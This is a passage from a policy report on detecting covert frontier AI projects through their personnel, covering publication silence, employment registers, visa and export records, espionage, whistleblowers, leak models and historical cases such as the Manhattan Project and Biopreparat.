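A more recent study, *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), searched CVs instead. The researchers were looking for people in IT consultancies who could work on AI safety, a task similar to an analyst's search for a hidden team. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services and together employed about 3.27 million people. They then used keyword filters and language models to assess LinkedIn CVs. Their median estimate was 1,121 people with strong research skills,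 with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

To measure the error, two people independently rated 585 CVs. The final method identified 79% of the CVs that the raters had accepted and correctly rejected 92.6% of the others. This is accurate enough to estimate a total, because a statistical model can allow for the errors, but far too inaccurate to pick out individuals. If the method were used to flag people, it would wrongly flag 7.4% of the 3.27 million, or about 242,000. It would correctly flag about 890 if the median estimate is right. Only about one flagged person in 270 would be a real specialist, and investigators would still have to find out whether that specialist was doing secret work.

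The method also failed badly on Anthropic, which is known to employ many specialists, estimating that it had nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 staff. Schons and colleagues attribute this partly to starting assumptions that suited consultancies, where such people are rare, and partly to having only keyword data for the company. A covert project could cause the same error, because it would concentrate specialists in an organisation where an analyst expected few.

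Papers are more useful for identifying staff when a company publishes under its own name. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. The study describes a frontier team in detail, but it relied on names that DeepSeek had published. An analyst looking for an unknown team would first have to find the names.

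### How many people can do frontier work

The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and says the group critical to frontier development is commonly believed to number in the hundreds. By its estimates, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. These figures are from 2025, and the leading companies have grown since.

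Scher and Thiergart give a lower figure of hundreds to thousands, even though they include experts in chip design and fabrication. Scher's later estimate of tens of thousands probably differs more because of definitions than evidence. A few hundred people may have led the hardest parts of recent frontier projects, while many thousands could contribute usefully to the next one.

If a project could not succeed without someone from a group of 500, a foreign government could follow all 500 individually, but if capable people from a pool of 20,000 would be enough, it would have to search records in bulk and accept many more errors. DeepSeek is some evidence that the larger pool would be enough, because it came close to the frontier with many staff who had never worked at a leading American company.

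Author lists give a rough idea of team size. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model lists about 200 authors, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Companies differ in whom they credit, which may explain much of the gap. A covert team of 300 is plausible but towards the small end of this range.

### When specialists stop publishing

A group of active researchers that suddenly stops publishing may have begun secret work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew that conclusion about American nuclear physicists in 1942. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other researchers also stop publishing.

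Suppose that 300 of 20,000 specialists join a covert project. Of those 300, 95% stop publishing, as do 30% of the other 19,700. (These figures are illustrative.) That makes 285 silent project members and 5,910 other silent specialists:

probability that a silent specialist is in the project = 285 ÷ (285 + 5,910) ≈ 4.6%

Before the analyst looked at publications, the probability that a given specialist belonged to the project was 300 in 20,000, or 1.5%. Project members are about 3.2 times as likely as others to stop publishing, so learning that a specialist has stopped roughly triples that probability. The likelihood ratio of 3.2 is much lower than the 90 in the hypothetical test used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule.

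| Share of other specialists who stop publishing | Other silent specialists | Probability that a silent specialist is in the project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 985 | 22% |
| 10% | 1,970 | 13% |
| 30% | 5,910 | 4.6% |
| 60% | 11,820 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 17,730 | 1.6% |

When nearly all AI researchers published, a researcher's silence was a better sign of covert work. Companies now have strong reasons to keep their methods secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival that learns a company's methods can save a lot of money. At the highest security levels the paper describes, an employer would restrict researchers' travel and communication and divide up the work so that few people understood all of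 it. From outside, a commercial laboratory with that much security would look much like a covert project.

A treaty could make a specialist's silence an even weaker signal, just when governments would most want to use it. Scher informally estimates that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Many law-abiding researchers would then stop publishing on the subject, and some permitted work would need official review before it could appear. If 90% of specialists fell silent for such reasons, the probability that any one of them had joined a covert project would be 1.6%, almost exactly the base rate.

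An analyst may also need a year or two to be confident that a researcher has stopped publishing, by which time a secret project's builders could have finished a large data centre. If a researcher averages two papers a year and they appear at random, there is a 14% chance (e⁻²) of none in a given year. For someone who averages one a year, the chance is 37%. Over two years, these chances fall to about 2% and 14%. Papers already under review will also keep appearing for months after their author has joined the project.

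### Adding employers, moves and co-authors

Other records can make a specialist's silence more informative, because a project is likely to recruit people who know one another, take them from their jobs at about the same time and bring many of them to the same place. The next table applies these clues one at a time, again using invented but plausible percentages.

| Evidence | Share of project members who fit | Share of others who fit | Project members left | Others left | Probability |
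|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped publishing | 95% | 30% | 285 | 5,910 | 4.6% |
| Had written papers with several others who stopped | 60% | 10% | 171 | 591 | 22% |
| Left their employer within six months of those co-authors | 70% | 10% | 120 | 59 | 67% |
| Moved to the same city as those co-authors | 50% | 10% | 60 | 6 | 91% |

By the last row, the analyst has lost track of 240 of the 300 project members. That may not matter, because the aim is to discover the project, and 60 names in one city are an excellent lead.

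The weakness is the assumption that the clues are independent among people outside the project. Former colleagues who start a company and say nothing about it until they have a product fit every row of the table. If ten such start-ups, each with 20 specialists, passed all the filters, the final probability would fall from 91% to about 23%. The records would still have narrowed the search from 20,000 people to fewer than 300, but the analyst would need other evidence, perhaps from the start-ups' investors, customers or eventual products, to tell a secret state project from a secretive company.

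The calculation also assumes that everyone on the project used to publish. New graduates have no publication record to interrupt, and neither do many of the engineers who keep large clusters running. If half the team had never published, silence alone would give a probability of only about 2.3%. A state that trains many specialists at home can more easily staff a project with people foreign analysts have no record of.

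### Registers of employment

Some treaty proposals would have governments record where specialists work instead of leaving analysts to infer it. Scher and Thiergart include "tracking of relevant personnel" among their verification methods, to confirm that experts are not contributing to covert national projects. They rate it highly feasible within a year, but all their ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of them. In their short entry, they do not specify what officials would record or who would do it.

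*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty under which each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers working close to restricted subjects. An international Research Controls division would develop ways to verify the research ban, which could include monitoring the employment status of people who have worked on restricted subjects or are working in adjacent areas. The United States and China would help carry out the checks, and the results would go to an executive council initially made up of those two countries.

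The draft does not define employment status. A useful register would need at least each person's name, employer, role and dates of employment, plus some way to check that the entries were true. The draft allows for interviews, which the researcher's own government could oversee, and for auditors inside selected organisations.

The International Science and Technology Center was established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It is a better precedent for paying scientists than for monitoring them, because they had a financial reason to stay in touch with it. The centre also depended on the consent of the countries where the scientists lived, and Russia withdrew in 2015.

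The most serious practical objection to a register is that a government hiding a project could invent jobs for its staff. A register would therefore work better against a company or a group of academics than against the state that maintained it. But even a false entry gives inspectors a claim to check, which they would not have if there were no register and the researcher said nothing. If the register places a researcher at a university, inspectors can ask which courses the researcher teaches and speak to colleagues in the department.

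Privacy is a strong objection too, because most people on the register would not be suspected of anything. About 5,000 technical staff at known companies might accept monitoring as a condition of sensitive work, as people with security clearances do. Monitoring 70,000 conference attendees would be much harder to justify, since many of them would have no connection with frontier research. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, verification tools could be used for political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. A list of a country's most valuable specialists would also be useful to foreign spies.

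Freedom of association is a further difficulty. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let a state force a civil rights organisation to reveal its members, because exposure could deter people from joining. Employment is different, and governments already record it for tax. But silence was more informative when combined with clues about whom people had worked with and followed to new jobs. A register that recorded those relationships would detect more but intrude further on freedom of association.

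Monitoring employers instead of individuals would avoid some of these problems, and the draft's commentary suggests it as a cheaper option for semiconductor manufacturers. It would work for declared companies but would not reveal where someone went after leaving one.

### Deemed exports and US persons

Governments already collect some information about specialists through export law. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A company that wants a Chinese engineer to work with controlled chip designs may need a licence from BIS, even if the designs never leave the country.

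The licence application describes the person's background, the job and the technology involved. But the rule does not apply to permanent residents, published information or most fundamental research, and it covers chip technology much more fully than methods for training AI models. A Chinese citizen who works in China for a Chinese project, using Chinese technology, needs no licence. The applications are therefore more useful for identifying people who once had access to important technology than for finding out what they do after leaving.

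Since October 2022 the United States has also required US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of chips at Chinese factories that make certain advanced types. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the country. The rule controls the person's help, so it can apply even if every machine and component is foreign.

The rule almost immediately led foreign equipment makers to tell American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and some Chinese chip companies lost senior staff. It also gave people a reason to read company filings that were already public. *The Wall Street Journal* examined these filings and identified at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese semiconductor companies.

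The October 2022 limits concern chip factories, so they reveal little about AI development. An American who trains models for an ordinary Chinese company falls outside them. A separate rule restricts support for Chinese military intelligence, but the authorities would have to know about the work before they could enforce the rule. Someone who gives up US citizenship to continue working in China may appear on a list of names that the US government publishes every quarter, but the list does not include occupations.

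### What visa files contain

A visa application can be more revealing than a professional profile because the applicant has to answer an official's questions. Scientists applying to enter the United States may have to provide a CV, a list of publications, a research plan and details of funding. If their research topic is sensitive, the consular officer can request a security review from Washington.

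Since June 2020, the United States has also barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. By that September it had revoked more than 1,000 visas. A refusal shows that officials were worried about an institution or a subject, but not that the applicant had done secret work. Refusals also mean the United States learns less later, because someone who stays in China will not tell an American employer or university about a new job.

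Work visas leave a partly public record. Before an American company can hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, it must file an application with the Labor Department, which publishes the employer, job title, wage and place of work. The company must also state on the visa petition whether the job requires a deemed export licence. A foreign analyst could use the public data to notice an unfamiliar company hiring machine-learning engineers near a new data centre. The data would be less useful for detecting a secret American government project, which would probably employ citizens with security clearances.

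None of these files covers specialists who never apply to enter the country, so US files omit much of the workforce that a covert Chinese project would use.

### The China Initiative

Between November 2018 and February 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative used criminal investigations to look for economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. It also came to cover academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding.

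The Justice Department never published a complete list of its China Initiative cases, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled one. By late 2021 it had found 77. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned whether researchers had been honest in their disclosures. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted.

Charles Lieber's conviction and the collapse of the case against Gang Chen were two of the best-known results. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial for allegedly failing to disclose his links to a Chinese university, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

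These investigations could reveal much more about a person than public records can, because agents obtained emails, contracts, travel records and grant applications. But agents had to choose a suspect first, and the academic cases mostly concerned undisclosed relationships, which are a poor guide to secret research. Cases that ended without a conviction also took up investigators' time and seriously harmed the people accused.

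When the department closed the programme, it said it had found no bias in its decisions, but that the programme's name and the grouping of cases had created a harmful perception of bias. The prosecutions may also have made migration harder to interpret. Yu Xie and colleagues tracked moves through the affiliations on scientific papers and found that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving the United States. Many of the 1,304 such scientists they surveyed were afraid or had considered leaving. Fear of investigation is an innocent reason to move to China, and the more people move for that reason, the less a move suggests recruitment into a secret project.

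### China's travel limits

China has recently begun to restrict the movement of AI specialists in private companies, as it has long done for nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the authorities questioned two co-founders of the AI company Manus about possible breaches of investment rules, then barred them from leaving the country. Meta had bought Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing later ordered it to undo the purchase.

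Wider restrictions on researchers began at DeepSeek and had spread to other private companies by May. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking leading engineers to hand over their passports. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that people doing "advanced AI work" of strategic importance needed official approval to travel abroad.

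The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that, since 1 July, new regulations in China have restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad, or training people across borders, in connection with prohibited exports. On 15 September, China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips.

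The travel limits make a researcher's absence from foreign conferences a weaker sign of secret work, just as commercial secrecy does for a lack of published papers. When most senior researchers could travel freely, a sudden absence might have suggested that someone had joined a secret project. Now it may only mean that the person works for DeepSeek or Alibaba. The limits also reduce the number of specialists whom foreigners can meet and question. They may increase that number among people early in their careers, since Business Standard suggests that engineers with global ambitions may leave before the rules apply to them.

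Beijing is notifying people of the restrictions individually and plans to add more names over time, so it must have a list of specialists whose work it considers vital to state security. An engineer on that list who worked at an obscure institute with no known AI programme would be a much better lead than a gap in a publication record. But the list is secret, and what outsiders know of it comes from people who agreed to talk to reporters.

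## Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

Skilled staff can provide information about a covert frontier AI project, as well as being a sign that it exists. An engineer who works on the project may be able to tell a foreign government who runs it, what it is training and how well the training is going. Hardware is least informative on these points.

A person's account is harder to check than a photograph. An engineer may know only one part of a covert project, misunderstand the rest, or be lying for money. There may also be no engineer willing to talk.

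### Five ways staff can reveal a project

| Route | What the person does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Stays in the job and secretly reports to a foreign intelligence service | Access, a motive, safe communication, and a service able to check the reports |
| Defector | Leaves the country and tells a foreign government about the work | A way out, often for a family too, and a government willing to take them in |
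| Whistleblower | Reports the project because they think it is illegal or dangerous | Somewhere to report, protection afterwards, and someone who believes them |
| Careless disclosure | Gives something away by accident | An observer who notices it and understands what it means |
| Formal interview | Answers an inspector's questions under a law or treaty | A right of access, the names of the right people, and freedom to answer honestly |

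An agent who stays in place can look up answers to new questions, sometimes for years. Huang Yu, a computer technician at a Chinese research institute, sold a foreign service about 150,000 secret documents over roughly a decade, according to Chinese state television, which reported his death sentence in 2016. A defector can speak freely and at length, but their knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave. A defector's account of AI training methods could be obsolete within a year, although it would still establish that the project existed and where it was.

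Staff can reveal information through carelessness as well as disloyalty. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, mentions a Russian submarine commander who was reportedly killed after logging his daily run on a fitness app. The log was useful because someone already knew who he was, so an unknown AI engineer's running route would reveal very little.

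### Do large teams always leak?

People often dismiss the idea of a large secret project on the grounds that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on this. His model gives each of the N people in on a secret the same small probability, p, of leaking it in any year, and assumes that a single leak is enough to expose it. The probability that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant rate, which for a team of constant size gives:

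probability of exposure by year t = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated p from three American secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin was known to cure it. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic science at the FBI's laboratory.

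Grimes assumed that the probability of exposure was at least 50% by the time each secret came out, then solved the formula for p. For the FBI case, with 500 people and six years, the yearly rate is ln 2 ÷ 6, or 0.1155, and p is 1 − (1 − 0.1155)^(1/500), or about 245 in a million. The last column of the table applies each rate to a covert project with 500 staff that must stay secret for three years.

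| Basis for the rate | People counted | Years kept secret | Leaks per million people per year | Exposure of 500 people within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.6% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.6% |
| FBI, from the laboratory's opening in 1932 | 500 | 66 | 21 | 3% |
| FBI, from 1992 | 500 | 6 | 245 | 29% |
| Rate needed for even odds | – | – | 525 | 50% |

Even at the highest rate, the project would have a 71% chance of staying secret. At the lowest rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would have only a 4% chance of exposure in ten years, although the paper's summary concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more "quickly become untenable". The paper is the best-known attempt to prove that large teams always leak, but it gives little support to that claim for teams of this size.

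The sixty-fold gap between the lowest and highest rates comes entirely from the headcounts. Grimes gave the PRISM and FBI secrets the same lifetime, but divided by 30,000 people for PRISM and 500 for the FBI. The 30,000 is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If 500 of them had known, the two rates would have been identical. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to show that a faked moon landing would have been exposed even on assumptions that favoured the conspirators.

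Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced the formula for teams whose size changes over time. The old and new formulas are the same for a constant team, so the figures above do not change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected model but takes its leak rate from the 2016 estimates, so it adds no new evidence about p.

### What the leak model leaves out

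Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticises the evidence behind the model. It consists of only three cases, which have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals, whereas Snowden had to take extraordinary personal risks. All three secrets also came out, and leaving out the secrets that never did, which nobody can count, probably makes p too high. Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many secrets have to last only until they have served their purpose. Three years might be enough for a covert AI project.

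The model also assumes that everyone on the project is equally informed, when perhaps 50 of the 500 would know its full purpose. At the highest rate, the chance that at least one of those 50 leaks within three years is under 4%. The other 450 could still reveal a good deal. For example, a technician who doesn't know what an AI model is for can report that a windowless building contains 20,000 chips. Leaks may not be independent, since one frightening accident could give hundreds of people a reason to talk in the same week.

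For a foreign government, the most important limitation is that Grimes estimated the rate of public exposure, whereas a rival intelligence service only needs to learn the secret itself. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project kept Moscow informed while the project was still secret from the American public. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, so a service in contact with him could have known about the laboratory's problems years before the public did.

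The rate of private discovery could be much higher than Grimes's figures, because an intelligence service can choose the most promising staff and offer them money or a new life. If it could recruit one person in 500 each year, it would have about an 85% chance of learning of the project within three years. The rate could be much lower, because a secret state project would vet its staff and watch them closely, and they would know the penalty for talking. Nobody has published an estimate of this rate.

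### Does AI help the spy or the spy-catcher?

Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more important. He is a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (someone who recruits and handles agents). The article appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are his own.

He gives three reasons. AI will make technical collection cheap enough for every country to do well, so countries will increasingly have to rely on human sources for an advantage over rivals. AI will also flood electronic channels with convincing fakes. If a government generated ten false phone calls for every real one of interest, intercepting them could do more harm than good unless a human agent could say which were real. Finally, AI may make electronic communication less secure, which would favour older ways of passing messages by hand.

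The first reason matters less for detecting a covert project than for competition between intelligence services, because a satellite image that shows whether a secret data centre exists is just as useful to a government if five others have it too. The second reason applies directly, because a state could fake the payrolls, publications and messages that analysts use to trace specialists.

Mulligan also thinks AI workers may have unusual motives for becoming sources. Many have doubts about their work, and some think the danger from AI makes rivalry between countries trivial. He suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. On a covert project, the staff who worry most about safety may therefore be the most likely to talk. But Mulligan doubts that most case officers would notice a valuable remark about AI-related technology, so he recommends basic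 training for all of them.

More sources would also bring more false ones. Mulligan writes that most people who walk in offering secrets are deranged, making them up, planted by a hostile service or otherwise unhelpful. Language models now help fabricators produce consistent stories and forge supporting documents. A government official who wanted extra income could claim to know about a secret AI laboratory, and an intelligence service would struggle to disprove the claim.

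The opposing argument is that surveillance is making agents too difficult to run. CSIS calls traditional methods "dangerously obsolete". In 2010, investigators in Dubai used camera footage, travel records and phone records to identify an Israeli assassination team within a month. Facial recognition now lets a security service take one picture of a suspected intelligence officer and search years of footage for everyone that officer has met. By 2018, according to a senior CIA technology officer, surveillance in many places was so advanced that local services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers to know where they were.

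*The New York Times* reported in 2017 that the Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a mole or a breach of the agency's covert communications was to blame.

Mulligan accepts much of this. He expects AI to detect brief exchanges between an intelligence officer and a passer-by, and to catch small mistakes that earlier surveillance would have missed. But he thinks detection is limited by the number of innocent acts that look similar. No security service can investigate every piece of litter dropped in a city in case it contains a message, but it can investigate every piece dropped by a known intelligence officer, so the officer's cover becomes more important.

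The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mulligan says that human intelligence can become more valuable while its supply falls. For detection, supply matters more, because the greater value of sources does not make a particular project more likely to contain one. The evidence on supply favours the pessimists, at least for agents who live and meet their handlers in a heavily monitored country. Specialists who travel are easier to approach, so China's travel limits have an obvious counter-intelligence use.

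The same kind of data can expose a secret state team. According to CSIS, the investigative group Bellingcat used leaked phone data and flight records to identify the Russian agents who had apparently followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning in 2020. Bellingcat could compare the records with Navalny's journeys. Someone looking for a covert AI team would have no such starting point until they learned of a site, a purchase or a name.

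### The listening device at OpenAI

A recent American case shows what an insider might collect and how hard it can be to tell who, if anyone, the insider works for. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

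He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported that he was free on bond by 25 November. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on the laptop of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, says prosecutors claim he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also allege that he photographed a confidential document with the terms of a deal with another company. If this is true, one person collected information about plans and relationships that satellite images and customs records would not contain.

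It remains unclear whether the former OpenAI engineer was working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors allege that he had contact with a Saudi minister and, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, with the Saudi royal family. They also say that a Saudi military official bought his family's plane tickets. His lawyers reply that the official is a relative by marriage and that the government has produced no evidence that their client worked for Saudi intelligence. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

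The alleged methods also left plenty of evidence. Cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, and prosecutors say he repeatedly asked an OpenAI productivity tool about the company's meetings with Saudi organisations. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the device to him. An insider on a covert project would probably face stricter vetting before being hired and closer monitoring afterwards.

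### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that no foreign service has heard of, because they make the first contact. Most of the verification proposals mentioned earlier would protect them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American AI law protecting whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to managers or to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection from punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who installs chips has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

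The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current employees. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

These laws would therefore be most useful against a company that hides a project from its own government. They offer much less protection to someone who reveals a project the government is hiding, even in a democracy. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Neither law protects an employee who takes secrets to a rival state.

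Employers and staff can also disagree about what counts as whistleblowing. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that the researchers disputed the circumstances and warned about the effect on employees' freedom to discuss AI safety. Whether the law protects someone in that position depends on what they disclosed and to whom, and few employees could be sure of the answer before they spoke.

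In an authoritarian state, the government that promised to protect whistleblowers could also be running the secret project. It would control the police, the courts and probably the reporting channel. Chinese law allows the death penalty for the most serious espionage, and since 2023 its definition of espionage has covered any documents or data related to national security and interests. An engineer's report of a treaty violation to an international body could easily count as espionage under that definition, even if the treaty protected whistleblowers.

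A treaty could still help if other members protected informants from outside, by running a confidential channel and promising asylum to them and their families. Members could also pay informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed giving people who reported chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. But money and asylum are of little use to someone who can't leave, or whose family can't. Rewards would also lead more people to invent reports.

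### Interviews as verification

Formal interviews let inspectors question staff who have not volunteered information. Inspectors can ask ten engineers separately when a training run started or why half the chips were idle in May, then compare the answers with one another and with power and payroll records. To deceive the inspectors, all ten would have to remember the same false details.

The value of an interview depends largely on whether the person feels free to answer. The draft treaty described earlier would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview, which might stop inspectors from stealing commercial secrets but would also discourage a confession. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people in private and to take them abroad with their families. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that by 7 March 2003 his team had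 asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on its terms. Investigators later found that Iraq had no active programme to build the weapons the inspectors were looking for, so the refusals had more to do with fear than with hidden weapons.

Technology may not solve this problem. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it kept that accuracy, inspectors who used it on 1,000 specialists, ten of whom were lying, would catch about ten liars and wrongly flag about 20 honest people. Only about a third of those flagged would be lying. Inspectors could reasonably use the results to choose whom to interview again, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a country of cheating.

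Inspectors can question the staff of a declared laboratory but not a team they don't know exists, so interviews are better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Interviews with a covert team's former colleagues can sometimes raise one. For example, if five people left a laboratory in the same month and none of their old team-mates could say where they had gone, inspectors could ask the government about them by name.

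## How past secret weapons programmes were discovered

Secret weapons programmes are the closest thing to a test of whether hardware or skilled staff is easier to detect, because governments have hidden large plants and workforces while determined rivals looked for both. Six are fairly well documented: the Manhattan Project, the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment, the A. Q. Khan procurement network, Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Syria's Al Kibar reactor. The accounts have gaps because governments protect their sources for decades.

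### The Manhattan Project

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that the American atomic bomb project had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944. Turnover was so high that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, worked on it at some point before the end of the war. At most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant and labour force to those of the American car industry.

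The American public learned of the Manhattan Project on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet government had known for years. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a secret group of British physicists, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. President Roosevelt approved further American work that same month.

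About six months later, in April 1942, Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin after noticing that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear physics. The physicist Rudolf Peierls describes the letter in his 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books. Flyorov correctly inferred that papers relevant to the bomb were being withheld. The editors of *Physical Review* published them only in 1946 (APS News, 2024). But Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter would have had any effect without the spies' reports.

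Accounts conflict on what Flyorov noticed. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the clue was that Americans had not responded to his 1940 paper on spontaneous fission. The blog adds that Moscow's pact with Nazi Germany gave Americans another reason to ignore a Soviet paper that year. German physicists could presumably have noticed the same gap in the journals, yet Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

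The Soviet Union was slow to act on good intelligence about the atomic bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the British material was a trap. Stalin waited until September 1942 to order even a small project, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's interest to the spies' reports, while the Wilson Center also credits pressure from Soviet scientists.

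According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material and a few physical samples, including 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Two of them separately provided the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Moscow that the design was not American disinformation. But even these well-placed sources made mistakes. In July 1945 they reported that the first test would take place on 10 July with a yield of 5 kilotons, but it took place on 16 July with a yield at least four times as large.

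The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes an official history in which counter-intelligence officers counted over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people. That is about three cases for every 1,000 people who ever worked on the project. At that rate, a team of 500 would produce one or two. Many of the cases were presumably trivial, and none made the bomb public knowledge before Hiroshima. Grimes's leak model counts only public exposure, so it would class the project as a well-kept secret even though a rival government knew about the project almost from the start.

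### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s as a nominally civilian pharmaceutical agency, at about the time it joined the treaty banning biological weapons. Some Biopreparat institutes produced vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, the agency's former deputy director, said it employed more than 30,000 people and the whole Soviet biological weapons programme, including military laboratories, about 60,000.

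Western governments had physical clues to the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found that explanation plausible. Satellite images showed suspicious sites elsewhere, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

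In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described the organisation's purpose and scale, which images of its sites could not show. British and American experts visited four of the sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the programme was offensive, although their hosts offered innocent explanations for nearly everything they saw.

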